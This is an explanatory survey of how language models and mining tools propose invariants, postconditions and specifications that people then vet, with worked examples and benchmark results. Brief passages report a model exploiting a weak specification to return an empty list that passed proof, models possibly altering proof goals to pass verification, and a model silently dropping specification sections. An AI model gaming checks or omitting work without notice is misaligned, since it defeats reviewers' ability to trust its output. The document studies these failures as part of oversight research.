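# AI-proposed invariants and specifications under human review

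## What does the AI propose, and what does the person decide?

People who cannot tell whether an answer is right can often state conditions that any right answer must meet. Someone who asks a program for the shortest route between two towns may not know which route that is, but knows that on two-way roads the shortest way back must be equally long. A condition of this kind that a machine can check is called a constraint. Writing constraints is slow and takes expertise, so researchers have a language model or a tool that mines existing programs propose them, and ask people only to accept or reject them. A machine then checks every answer against the accepted constraints. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from software engineering, where researchers can establish the right answers by other means and count the mistakes.

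A software test runs a program on some input and then needs a test oracle, something that decides whether the output is correct. For most real programs, nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out by hand takes too much work. Testers knew about this difficulty long before language models. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, calls it the oracle problem, which is its usual name.

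Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, pointed out that it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest path through a sizable network. If the links run both ways, though, a tester can run the program again from the end back to the start and compare the two distances. If the distances differ, the program is wrong, but it may also be wrong when they agree. The same limit applies to nearly every constraint in the chapters that follow.

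Sorting a list of numbers is a convenient task on which to define the terms, because everyone agrees what the right answer is.

| Term | Meaning | Example from sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What must hold of the inputs before a program runs | The list has at least one element |
| Postcondition | What must hold of the result after the program has run | No element is larger than the one after it |
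| Invariant | A condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point, or throughout the life of a data structure | At each pass of the loop, the part of the list behind it is in order |
| Metamorphic relation | A rule linking the outputs for related inputs | Shuffling the input leaves the output unchanged |
| Specification | A set of constraints meant to fix what the program must do, in a form a machine can check | The output is in order and has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times |

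Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, use invariants to specify a family of sorting algorithms and explain what an invariant is for. The steps before the loop make it true and each pass keeps it true, so it is still true when the loop stops. By then the part of the list that the loop has passed is the whole list, so the invariant gives the postcondition. A metamorphic relation needs two runs of the program but no knowledge of what happens inside it. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses that someone writes the relation once and it can then check millions of automatically generated inputs without any labelled answers.

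### From proposal to enforcement

The procedure has four steps. A proposer, which may be a model or a mining tool, begins by generating candidates, constraints that no person has yet accepted. Suppose that for a sorting program it produces these five:

- the output is as long as the input
- no element is larger than the one after it
- every element is smaller than the one after it
- the output has zero or more elements
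- the output begins with 1

Programs then discard the plainly bad candidates. The one about beginning with 1 fits the lists the proposer happened to work from, but a single run on [5, 3] refutes it. "Zero or more elements" is vacuous because every list satisfies it. A program can detect this by testing the candidate on deliberately altered outputs, called mutants, and finding that it rejects none.

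In the third step, a person accepts, rejects or amends each remaining candidate. For example, "every element is smaller than the one after it" will have passed the earlier automated steps if none of the test lists contained a repeated number, so the person has to notice that it wrongly rejects [1, 2, 2], which is correctly sorted. In the last step, a machine applies the accepted set to every answer that arrives. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) argues for keeping such checks separate from any particular test input, so that they also apply to new tests and to real runs of the program after its release.

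People use AI to propose specifications because writing them by hand takes a lot of time. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers with years of experience in theorem proving spent several person-weeks writing and cross-reviewing specifications for 164 short programming exercises. Software teams have started to give the drafting to AI. In a practice that *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) calls "self-spec", a model drafts a specification from a brief prompt, and people review and refine it before an agent writes any code.

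A person who vets a constraint proposed by a model can give it a firmer basis than the model's guess, which may be all it has at first. Mughal and Bilal note that two assertions can be identical character for character even though one encodes a written requirement and the other only a model's guess. They advise asking, for any oracle, what one would cite to defend its verdict. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reach verdicts without any specification.

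### What "remove duplicates" means

Most requests are less clear than "sort this list". *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a position paper from Microsoft Research, gives the example of a programmer who wants to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical language model writes code for the first reading, which runs and looks right but is wrong for anyone who meant the second.

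Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading has two parts: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. Below are the results of checking five possible outputs against it.

| Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Everything in the result occurs once in the input | Everything that occurs once in the input is in the result |
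|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | fails | holds |
| [ ] (the empty list) | holds | fails |
| [1, 3, 4] | holds | holds |
| [4, 3, 1] | holds | holds |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | holds | holds |

The first part rules out the 2 and so settles which reading is meant. The code hid this ambiguity, but the programmer can now resolve it by accepting or rejecting the candidate. A programmer who wanted [1, 2, 3, 4] can see the mismatch without running anything and will reject it.

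The postcondition is still incomplete. It allows [1, 1, 3, 4], which is wrong on either reading, and [4, 3, 1], which is wrong if order matters, which the request leaves open. Requiring that no number occur twice in the result would exclude [1, 1, 3, 4]. The obvious way to specify the order as well is to require that the result equal the input with every repeated number removed, but that is very nearly the program itself, so a person vetting it is reviewing code again.

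Lahiri orders specifications by how much of the intended behaviour they define. Tests define the least. A test might require that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] give [1, 3, 4]. Code contracts come next. They are conditions like the two above, which the computer checks whenever the program runs. Logical contracts, written in languages such as Dafny and Verus, can express conditions over all possible inputs. Checking them takes a verifier, a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification for all inputs. Domain-specific languages, small notations built for one kind of task, define the most. Their descriptions are complete enough for a compiler to generate correct code from them. One such system has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats.

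Tests, the easiest proposals in this range to review, help least when nobody knows the right answer. To approve a test, a person must know the right output for that input. This is easy for a list of five numbers (TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, asks users about tests on lists this short), but for a hard problem the right output is unknown. A postcondition or a metamorphic relation requires less knowledge, since a person can judge it true without knowing the right output for any input.

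Someone has to decide whether a specification is the right one, wherever it lies on the range, and Lahiri argues that only the user can. A tester can check code against a specification, but can check the specification only against what the user intended. The programmer who wants [1, 2, 3, 4] and the one who wants [1, 3, 4] should give opposite verdicts on the same postcondition because they intend different results.

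This holds for requests, where the right answer depends on what the user intended, but not for the shortest route, where a constraint is mathematically true or false and the person vetting it can be mistaken. Hard scientific questions are more like the route than the list of duplicates, so success in getting users to recognise what they meant is weak evidence that people could vet constraints on such questions.

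### Two ways for vetting to fail

A constraint or specification is sound if it never rejects a right answer. A specification is complete if it rejects every wrong one. In practice, completeness is a matter of degree, and researchers estimate it by counting the mutants that a specification catches. For sorting, requiring each element to be smaller than the next is unsound, because it rejects correctly sorted lists with repeated elements, such as [1, 2, 2]. The specification in the table of terms, which requires the output to be in order and have the same elements as the input, is both sound and complete.

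If a person accepts a false constraint, the machine may reject correct answers. In ordinary software, somebody is likely to notice because a working program keeps failing its checks. A false constraint is harder to detect when nobody knows the correct answers, because rejecting a correct answer looks the same as catching an error.

It can also go wrong when the person makes no mistake, because they may never be shown a constraint that the set needs. In the earlier sorting example with five candidates, someone who accepts equal length and non-decreasing order, and rejects the strict version, has judged every item correctly. But a program that fills the list with copies of its smallest element, turning [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1], still produces output of the right length and in order. It also satisfies the metamorphic relation, since shuffling the input does not change the output. No candidate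 required the output to keep the elements of the input, and a person who only accepts or rejects candidates is never prompted to ask for that constraint.

A verifier cannot detect that a specification demands too little, because it works from the specification and has no access to the original request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof succeeds.

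The case is realistic. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a specification, drawn from an existing benchmark, for a program that should sort a list and remove its duplicates. It required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this condition, because both halves are then false for every number. A quick reader misses this and takes the condition to mean that every input number must appear once. A language model wrote a program that used this loophole to return the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification, for finding the elements common to two lists, that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" even though the empty list satisfies it.

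Much therefore depends on the range of properties the AI proposes. In the banking case study in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), people reviewed the specification but never read the code line by line. The model contributed correct invariants that the human author had not stated, but it also sometimes dropped tasks or whole sections without notice once specifications ran past a few pages. The case study had no controlled measurement, but it suggests that an AI can introduce gaps in a specification as well as fill them.

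### Systems more capable than their overseers

Reviewing AI-proposed specifications also matters to researchers who work on scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Bowman and colleagues' definition of scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Reviewers could not judge such a system's answers directly, but they might still be able to judge a short list of conditions on those answers.

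*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. People cannot reliably judge whether its evaluation of a position is correct. But even an amateur can see that rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling does not change the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. On 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Turning the board changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. When the two evaluations differ, at least one must be wrong, but the check does not show which.

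The same reasoning applies to forecasts, where nobody knows the outcome yet. To be consistent, a model that gave Argentina an even chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least an even chance of getting through the group stage.

Fluri and colleagues wrote these rules themselves and mostly chose ones that always hold. They preferred soundness to completeness, so every violation is a real error, but many errors go undetected. For example, an engine that misjudged a position and its related positions in the same way would pass. Their experiment is good evidence that simple constraints can expose mistakes in a system far stronger than the people checking it, but it does not test whether people can vet constraints that a model proposes.

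Another argument is based on the volume of AI output. If agents make *r* changes to a program each day and reviewers can read only *c* of them, the share reviewed is *c*/*r*, which shrinks as the agents get faster. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, concludes that people should judge the decisions and contracts behind the changes rather than every change, because these are shorter, more stable and far fewer. The paper labels this as opinion. It also presents Gholinejad's own tool, which is built on this principle, but reports no measured effect for it.

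Some oversight researchers have begun to build on the approach. *FormalJudge* (2026) uses language models to turn plain-language requirements into formal specifications for the behaviour of AI agents, then leaves the verdict to a logic solver, which agents cannot sway by persuasion. However, a language model still does the translation, and the solver will enforce a mistranslated requirement as strictly as a correct one. Outside research, as of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

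## How are invariants mined from existing programs?

A tool can mine candidate invariants from a working program by recording what happens when the program runs or by analysing its code. Researchers built such tools long before language models, and current systems still use both methods to sort a model's proposals.

### Daikon: candidates from test runs

Daikon is the most widely used tool for mining invariants from test runs. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) reports that Daikon was run on programs with published invariants and recovered them.

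*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that infers likely invariants from a program's test runs. Daikon first adds code that records the values of the program's variables whenever a procedure starts or returns. Running the tests then produces a long list of records. Daikon has a library of 75 templates, such as *x* = *a*, *x* ≤ *y* and "*x* is sorted", and it forms candidates by filling the templates with the variables available at each point. It checks each candidate against the records and drops it at the first record that contradicts it. A statistical filter then estimates the probability that each surviving candidate would hold by chance in random data, and Daikon reports those for which the probability is low.

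Suppose a function returns the largest number in a list, and its tests call it on [3, 7], [2, 5, 9] and [4]. The table shows whether each of five candidate invariants holds in these runs and then in an extra run on [8, 1].

| Candidate | [3, 7] gives 7 | [2, 5, 9] gives 9 | [4] gives 4 | Extra run: [8, 1] gives 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result equals the first element | contradicted | | | |
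| The result equals the last element | holds | holds | holds | contradicted |
| The result is greater than 0 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| The result is an element of the list | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| No element is greater than the result | holds | holds | holds | holds |

The three original tests do not rule out the false candidate "the result equals the last element", because their lists all happen to be in ascending order. Three runs would be too few for it to pass the statistical filter, but it would easily pass with a hundred ascending lists. The run on [8, 1] rules it out. That run does not rule out "greater than 0", which is also false, so a person has to think of a list of negative numbers to reject it. The last two candidates together are a sound and complete specification of the function for any non-empty list, but the miner's output mixes them with a false candidate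 that fits the same runs.

Real test suites can also lead Daikon to report false invariants. Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025), in *ClassInvGen*, ran Daikon on a C++ vector, a list that can grow, and it reported that the elements are always sorted. The tests had only added elements in increasing order, as had the separate unit tests meant to catch such mistakes. Ernst and colleagues give the example of a stack whose tests never add a null value, so Daikon reports that no element is ever null. They consider this false report useful because it reveals a gap in the tests to the programmer.

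The number of false candidates Daikon produces depends heavily on the program. Nimmer and Ernst, in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, ran Daikon on 11 small Java programs and passed the output to ESC/Java, a checker that looks for possible errors in code without running it. ESC/Java confirmed 530 of the 554 candidates and needed only 55 more to rule out run-time errors. The conditions were favourable, since the largest program had about a thousand lines and the researchers had extended the test suites and left redundant candidates out of the count.

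*Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) reports much worse results on larger open-source C# projects. Two experienced programmers judged nearly 500 preconditions and postconditions that Daikon had inferred for 35 methods from seven projects. About 30% were valid, 40% were incorrect and 30% were irrelevant to the method. One method adds a number to a counter, but the tests called it only once on each counter, so Daikon inferred the precondition that the counter is zero. The raters marked a relevant candidate as invalid only if they had convincing evidence against it, so the true share of valid ones is probably a little below 30%. All the projects had substantial test suites, but Hellendoorn and colleagues argue that the state of a large program is too complex for any realistic suite to cover, and that a miner therefore needs to take the source code into account.

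### Houdini: candidates that a verifier cannot refute

Houdini uses a verifier instead of test runs. Flanagan and Leino built it because programmers were reluctant to write the annotations that ESC/Java needs (*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, 2000). It generates candidate annotations from the program text, such as all six comparisons (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥, >) between each integer field and the other fields or constants such as −1, 0 and 1. Many of these candidates contradict one another, which does no harm. The verifier checks all the candidates together, Houdini deletes the ones it refutes, and the process repeats until the verifier refutes none.

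The repetition is necessary because the verifier checks each candidate assuming the others hold. Betts, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation*, use a small loop to show how candidates depend on each other. Two variables, *i* and *j*, start at 0. While *i* is below 100, each pass adds 1 to *i* and 2 to *j*. The aim is to prove that *j* is 200 at the end. Suppose the pool contains the paper's two invariants, *j* = 2*i* and *j* ≤ 200, and two false ones.

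| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *j* = 2*i* | holds | holds | holds |
| *j* ≤ 200 | holds | holds | holds |
| *j* = 0 | refuted | | |
| *i* ≤ 1 | holds | refuted | |

In round 1, the verifier assumes all four candidates at the start of a pass. This forces both variables to be 0, so after the pass *i* is 1 and *j* is 2, which refutes *j* = 0 but not *i* ≤ 1. Without *j* = 0, a pass in round 2 can start with *i* = 1 and end with *i* = 2, which refutes *i* ≤ 1. The remaining two candidates still hold after round 3. When the loop stops, *i* is at least 100, so together they imply that *j* is 200.

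If the pool had lacked *j* = 2*i*, Houdini would also have deleted *j* ≤ 200, although it is true, because the verifier would have had to allow for a pass that starts with *j* at 200 and *i* at 5. No real run reaches that state, but no remaining candidate would have ruled it out. Houdini therefore loses some true candidates, but those it keeps hold for every possible run if the verifier is reliable, whereas Daikon's hold for the runs it recorded.

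Flanagan and Leino's tool Houdini generated 25,703 candidates for a program of 36,000 lines, and 31% of them were valid. Many of the valid ones were trivial, such as that an array's length is at least −1, and the candidates that Houdini keeps can be far too weak to reject a wrong program. Houdini also missed properties that need an "or", because it could only keep or delete whole candidates and had no templates containing an "or".

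### What language models add

A template miner can produce only the kinds of property built into it. A language model can write any condition that the programming language allows, and it can draw on comments and variable names as well as the code. For example, Sun and colleagues tested their tool ClassInvGen, which uses GPT-4o, on a self-balancing search tree, where the heights of the left and right branches below every node may differ by at most one. Checking this takes a small function that traverses the whole tree, and GPT-4o wrote one.

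ClassInvGen uses a language model to propose class invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every public operation on a data structure. The model also writes test programs that call the operations in various orders. These programs contain no expected results because they are used only to refute candidate invariants. ClassInvGen keeps the test suite that executes the most lines of code and checks each candidate before and after every call. If a candidate fails, the model gets the error message and up to three chances to repair it.

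Sun and colleagues tried this on nine standard data structures. Adding the generated tests raised the share of the model's invariants that passed a separate set of unit tests from 77% to 100%. The researchers then read the passing invariants and found them correct. They needed to read them because seven false invariants from Daikon had passed the same unit tests. Most of Daikon's correct invariants were of little use, since 27 of the 40 stated only that a pointer is not null and does not change.

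They also had a main author of Z3, a widely used theorem prover, review 56 invariants that ClassInvGen proposed for a complex part of its code. The reviewer found 11 distinct invariants that were correct and useful, including two that the developers had already written and the researchers had hidden from the model. Another five were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless, two were false, and the other 22 were repeats. The expert read 56 candidates to get nine useful new invariants, and far more of the candidates were trivial or repeated than false. This is one person's judgement of one module, but it suggests that reviewers can spend much of their effort on candidates that are true but add little.

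*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, October 2026) presents Oca, which keeps Daikon's basic procedure but replaces the templates with a language model. Oca gives the model the code of a Java method and the documentation of its class, and asks for up to five conditions that should hold at the method's start and up to five at its end. It discards tautologies and anything that does not compile, inserts the rest into the program and runs the project's own tests. Oca keeps a condition if the tests evaluate it at least once and never find it false.

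Since a candidate can be almost any code, checking it may change the program's data or never finish. If a test starts to fail after the candidates are added, Oca searches for the ones responsible and disables them. It also stops runs that hang. But such candidates can also express much more. One method in Spring, a popular Java framework, converts a collection to another type. Oca found that if the collection already has a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged. Daikon reported only that the method does not change one internal field.

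To compare the two tools, the researchers sampled 50 surviving invariants from each, spread over 19 methods in six projects. One researcher rewrote Daikon's output as Java expressions so that the notation would not reveal which tool had produced an invariant. The other two judged separately whether each invariant followed from the code and the programmer's expressed intent, or had survived only because no test contradicted it. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third judgement settled the rest. The researchers judged 9 of Oca's 50 invariants (18%) and 38 of Daikon's 50 (76%) to be false.

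The reviewers had built Oca, the sample was small, and someone familiar with Daikon may recognise its typical output in any notation. But these weaknesses do not easily explain so large a gap, and Daikon's rate is consistent with the poor results Hellendoorn and colleagues found seven years earlier. Oca used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, so language models can probably do better than 18%. Even so, if someone accepted all of Oca's surviving constraints without reading them, nearly one in five would be false.

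### Loop invariants that nobody needs to vet

Much of the work on language models and invariants concerns loop invariants for use inside a proof. These need no human approval because a verifier checks that the invariant holds at the start, still holds after every iteration and implies what must be true after the loop. *Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, 2026) points out that the proof fails if any of these checks fails. A bad invariant wastes computing time but cannot cause the verifier to accept an incorrect program.

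An invariant can also be true but unhelpful. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the verifier has to show that *x* is not 700 after a loop. The invariant *x* > 0 is true but does not exclude 700. The invariant that *x* leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 does exclude it, because 700 is a multiple of 7. The Quokka system uses the verifier to check whether each proposed invariant always holds and whether the goal follows from it. Quokka counts the goal as proved only if both checks succeed.

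The strongest model Wei and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, produced invariants that the verifier could confirm for 710 of 866 programs. But with a 60-second limit, the invariants helped the verifier settle only 21 programs that it could not settle alone. When Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier had run out of time, they found only seven false invariants. In 19 cases, the model had repeated the statement it was supposed to help prove.

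Other systems give the verifier's error messages back to the model and let it try again. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Given 782 verified programs from which the invariants and other proof hints had been deleted, the system restored enough of them to make 92.7% of the programs verify again. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) uses a version of Houdini to prune the model's guesses until the remaining ones can be proved together.

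A model could also pass verification by changing what has to be proved. Breen and colleagues therefore compare the preconditions and postconditions with the originals after every attempt, and reject any file that assumes a fact without proving it. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a stricter workflow, in which Claude turns a published algorithm into pseudocode and drafts the preconditions and postconditions. A person reviews and approves these, and a tool then locks them. The tool also locks every definition they depend on, because changing the definition of "connected", for example, could weaken a postcondition without changing its text.

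Claude then writes the loop invariants and the proof. The person supervising sometimes suggests a strategy but does not have to judge whether any particular invariant is true. The team applied the workflow to 37 complex algorithms, and many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. This division of labour works even when nobody knows the right answer in advance, as long as the answer comes with a proof a machine can check and a person has understood and approved the statement that the proof establishes.

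Postconditions and class invariants need vetting when they specify what a program should do, because no later step exposes a bad one. For example, if someone accepts "the result equals the last element" as the postcondition for finding the largest number, a program that returns the last element will pass every check.

### Actual and intended behaviour

Mining describes what a program does, including its bugs. Suppose the programmer in the earlier example assumed all lists arrive sorted and wrote a function that returns the last element. On [3, 7], [2, 5, 9] and [4] it gives the same results as a correct function, so Daikon keeps the same candidates. On [8, 1] it returns 1, so Daikon discards "no element is greater than the result", which the programmer wanted, and keeps "the result equals the last element", which is the bug. More tests only make the mined constraints describe the faulty program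 more accurately. A verifier does not help either, since it would prove the wrong candidate for all inputs.

Nimmer and Ernst acknowledge that their mined specifications describe a program's actual behaviour, which may differ from what the programmer intended. In established software the difference is often small, because people have used the program for years and corrected much of what they did not want. But people can't rely on the difference being small when a system gives answers that nobody can check. Constraints mined from that system's past answers would describe its usual behaviour, so an error it made consistently would look like a rule.

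Language models can infer some of what the programmer wanted from comments and documentation. Arvan and colleagues tested Oca and Daikon on 25 real bugs in five Java projects. They mined candidate invariants from the faulty version of each program, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug. They then ran those tests and looked for candidates that the faulty program violated but the repaired one did not. Oca had found such a candidate for nine bugs and Daikon for four.

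One of the bugs was in a method that adds up squared errors, a total that can never be negative. Its documentation specifies that the method should return zero if rounding produces a negative number. The faulty version returned about −0.000000000000007. Both tools had proposed that the result is at least zero, and the test that revealed the bug contradicted this.

The result depended on leaving those tests out of the mining run. If they had been included, they would have contradicted the correct candidates, and the tools would have discarded those candidates as false. When a program violates a candidate, either the candidate or the program is wrong, and only someone who knows what the program is for can tell which. A reviewer who sees only the surviving candidates can't make that judgment. Houdini's interface also showed the refuted candidates, in grey, each with a link to the line of code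 that had refuted it. Flanagan and Leino were surprised to find that this was the most important part of the interface.

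## How well do language models turn a description into a specification?

A miner needs an existing program, but a language model can also start from a description of what someone wants, with or without code, and write matching preconditions and postconditions. These candidates need not inherit a program's bugs, but descriptions are rarely precise. For example, a request for the most frequent element of a list does not settle what to return when two elements tie, or whether the list may be empty, so the model has to guess or leave these questions open.

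Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, give an example in Dafny. A function searches a list for a value, and its comment promises a position where the value occurs, or −1 if there is none. In separate attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three different postconditions for it:

- Weak: if the result is −1, the value is not in the list, and if the result is 0 or more, it is a position that holds the value.
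- Correct: the same, and the result is never less than −1.
- Strong: the same as the correct one, and no earlier position holds the value.

The table shows what each postcondition does with four possible results of searching for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], counting positions from 0.

| Result | Right according to the comment? | Weak | Correct | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
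| 3 | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| −2 | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| −1 | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The function scans the list from the left, so it always returns the first match. The verifier proved it correct against all three postconditions. The strong postcondition is true of this code, and a miner could well report it, but it is unsound because it would reject a program that returned the last match, which the comment allows. Faria and colleagues found the mistakes only because they also had tests that encoded what the comment meant.

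### Breaking the description into parts

Lahiri and three co-authors published nl2postcond, an early system for this task, in 2023. It prompts a model to write the whole postcondition at once, as an assertion in the program's own language. The team reported that these postconditions caught about one in eight of the bugs they tried from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects.

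Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, reran nl2postcond to compare it with their own system. Of nl2postcond's two prompts, the one for a detailed postcondition often produces one that rejects correct answers, while the one for a simple postcondition often produces one too weak to be useful. For a problem that asks whether two squares overlap, nl2postcond required only that the answer be "YES" or "NO". A reviewer would be right to accept that postcondition, but it would never catch a program that answered "YES" when the correct answer was "NO", or the reverse.

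Expecto, which uses GPT-4.1 mini, builds the specification from the top down. One of its test problems describes a grid in which some cells contain walls. A bomb clears every wall in its row and column, and the program must determine whether one bomb can clear the whole grid and, if so, where to put it. The model first writes an outline, which requires that a yes answer come with a valid position from which a bomb clears every wall, and that a no answer be given only when no such position exists. At this stage, "valid" and "clears every wall" are described only in words. The model then defines them one at a time, and a logic solver checks each definition against the examples in the problem.

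The solver can do this before the specification is finished. The problem description doesn't specify whether rows and columns are counted from 0 or 1, so only the accompanying example settles it: in a grid with a single cell, the right position is (1, 1). If the model defines "valid" by counting from 0, as programmers usually do, (1, 1) lies outside the grid, and the example fails however the model later defines "clears every wall". Expecto sends the error back to the model at once.

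| Specifications judged correct | Expecto | nl2postcond, detailed | nl2postcond, simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 short Python exercises (HumanEval+) | 103 | 86 | 83 |
| 127 harder competition problems (APPS) | 59 | 24 | 21 |
| 501 Java methods involved in real bugs (Defects4J) | 42 | 6 | 14 |

For the exercises and competition problems, Lee and Heo counted a specification as correct if it accepted all the right outputs and rejected more than half of a set of wrong ones, which they made by shuffling outputs between inputs. This is a lenient test of completeness, because shuffled outputs are often wildly wrong. Much of the gain came from writing the specification in parts. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the whole specification in one step, with the same checks afterwards, it got 26 of the harder problems right, and 88 of its specifications failed both requirements. When it worked part by part, it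 got 43 right and only 5 failed both. Trying three versions of each part raised the number right to 59 and took about 27 calls to the model per problem.

Expecto did far worse on real software. Of its 501 specifications for Java methods, 401 were sound on the tests, accepting every run they should have accepted, but were too incomplete to catch the bug. The rerun counts methods, whereas the original nl2postcond result counts bugs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but most bugs went undetected in both.

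The comparison also depends on examples with known answers. Lee and Heo gave Expecto three for each exercise or competition problem. Without them, Expecto could check only that a specification was neither contradictory nor true of everything, and the number of correct specifications for the 127 harder problems fell from 59 to 40. The lower figure is more relevant to a question that nobody can answer, unless someone can supply simpler cases of it with known answers.

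### Tracing each failure to a requirement

Another way to divide the work is to split the description. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which writes specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It first has a model break the description into atomic requirements, each stating one property that a test can check. A request for the most frequent element of a list becomes three requirements: the list is not empty, the result occurs at least as often as any other element, and a rule decides ties.

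The model then writes tests for each requirement. Some contain a correct output that the specification should accept, some a wrong output that it should reject, and some an input that the precondition should rule out. A traceability map links each test to its requirement. In the example, the first draft of the specification accepted 2 as the answer for [1, 2], which the rule for ties forbids. The map linked this test to the tie rule, so the system prompted the model to repair only that clause. Once every test passes, the model tries to write new tests that the specification fails, and any failure starts another round of repairs.

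Ye and colleagues tested VeriSpecGen on Verina, a benchmark whose own tests the system never had access to. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| The model judges and revises its own specification | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revision after failed tests, without splitting the description | 73.8 | 20.9 |
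| VeriSpecGen without the final attempts to break the specification | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

The smaller model did worse when given only failed tests than with no feedback. It improved only when it was also told which requirement each failure concerned. Training showed a similar pattern. Ye and colleagues ran VeriSpecGen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11,981 competition problems, obtained specifications for 6,842, and used the records to train smaller models. Training on finished specifications hardly helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose score rose from 29.4% to 30.4%. Training on the intermediate steps, such as splitting descriptions and repairing clauses, raised it to 47.6%.

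The maps might also help people review specifications, since they could compare each clause with one short requirement instead of searching the whole description. Ye and colleagues used the maps only for automatic repair, so it is unclear whether reviewers would catch more errors with them. Reviewers would also have to check the list of requirements against the original request, because a requirement that the model missed has no clause and no tests.

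VeriSpecGen has a further weakness when nobody knows the right answers. Its tests need correct outputs, which in these experiments came from a program written by a language model. Models can usually write such a program for Verina's problems. If a problem were too hard for them, the program's mistakes would become tests, and the repairs would change the specification to match those mistakes. Ambiguity causes a similar problem. If the model takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, its requirements, tests and program may all share that reading, so no test would fail.

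### What a score measures

Specifications are hard to score even when the right answers are known. One strict method is to prove a specification equivalent to one written by an expert, but these proofs are so hard that good specifications fail too. Yang and colleagues cite CLEVER, an earlier benchmark that required both equivalence proofs and a verified program, where the success rate was 0.6%.

Their alternative, Coins, tests specifications only on particular inputs and outputs. In one exercise, the elements of a list at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on must be sorted while the others stay where they were. Coins inserts one list and its correct result into the specification, and a model must then prove, in the proof language Rocq, that the specification accepts this pair. Coins repeats this for an average of 756 pairs per exercise. It then tries ten wrong outputs from mutants of the reference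 program, and the specification fails if the model can prove that it accepts any of them.

Six models wrote specifications for the 164 exercises, given each exercise's description and a working program. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for all of them.

| Model that wrote the specifications | Valid Rocq | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 15% |
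| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 1% |

These scores still depend heavily on how well Gemini can prove things. When Yang and colleagues ran the experts' specifications through the tests with correct outputs, only 30% passed all of them, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Most of the experts' specifications were presumably right, so a failure in Coins is weak evidence that a specification is wrong. The ranking of the models is more informative than the percentages.

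The tests with wrong outputs are also weak evidence. They eliminated no specification that had passed the tests with correct outputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass many tests are usually also precise. That may hold for short exercises, but each exercise had only ten wrong outputs, and if Gemini judged that a specification rejected one of them, Coins accepted that judgment without a proof.

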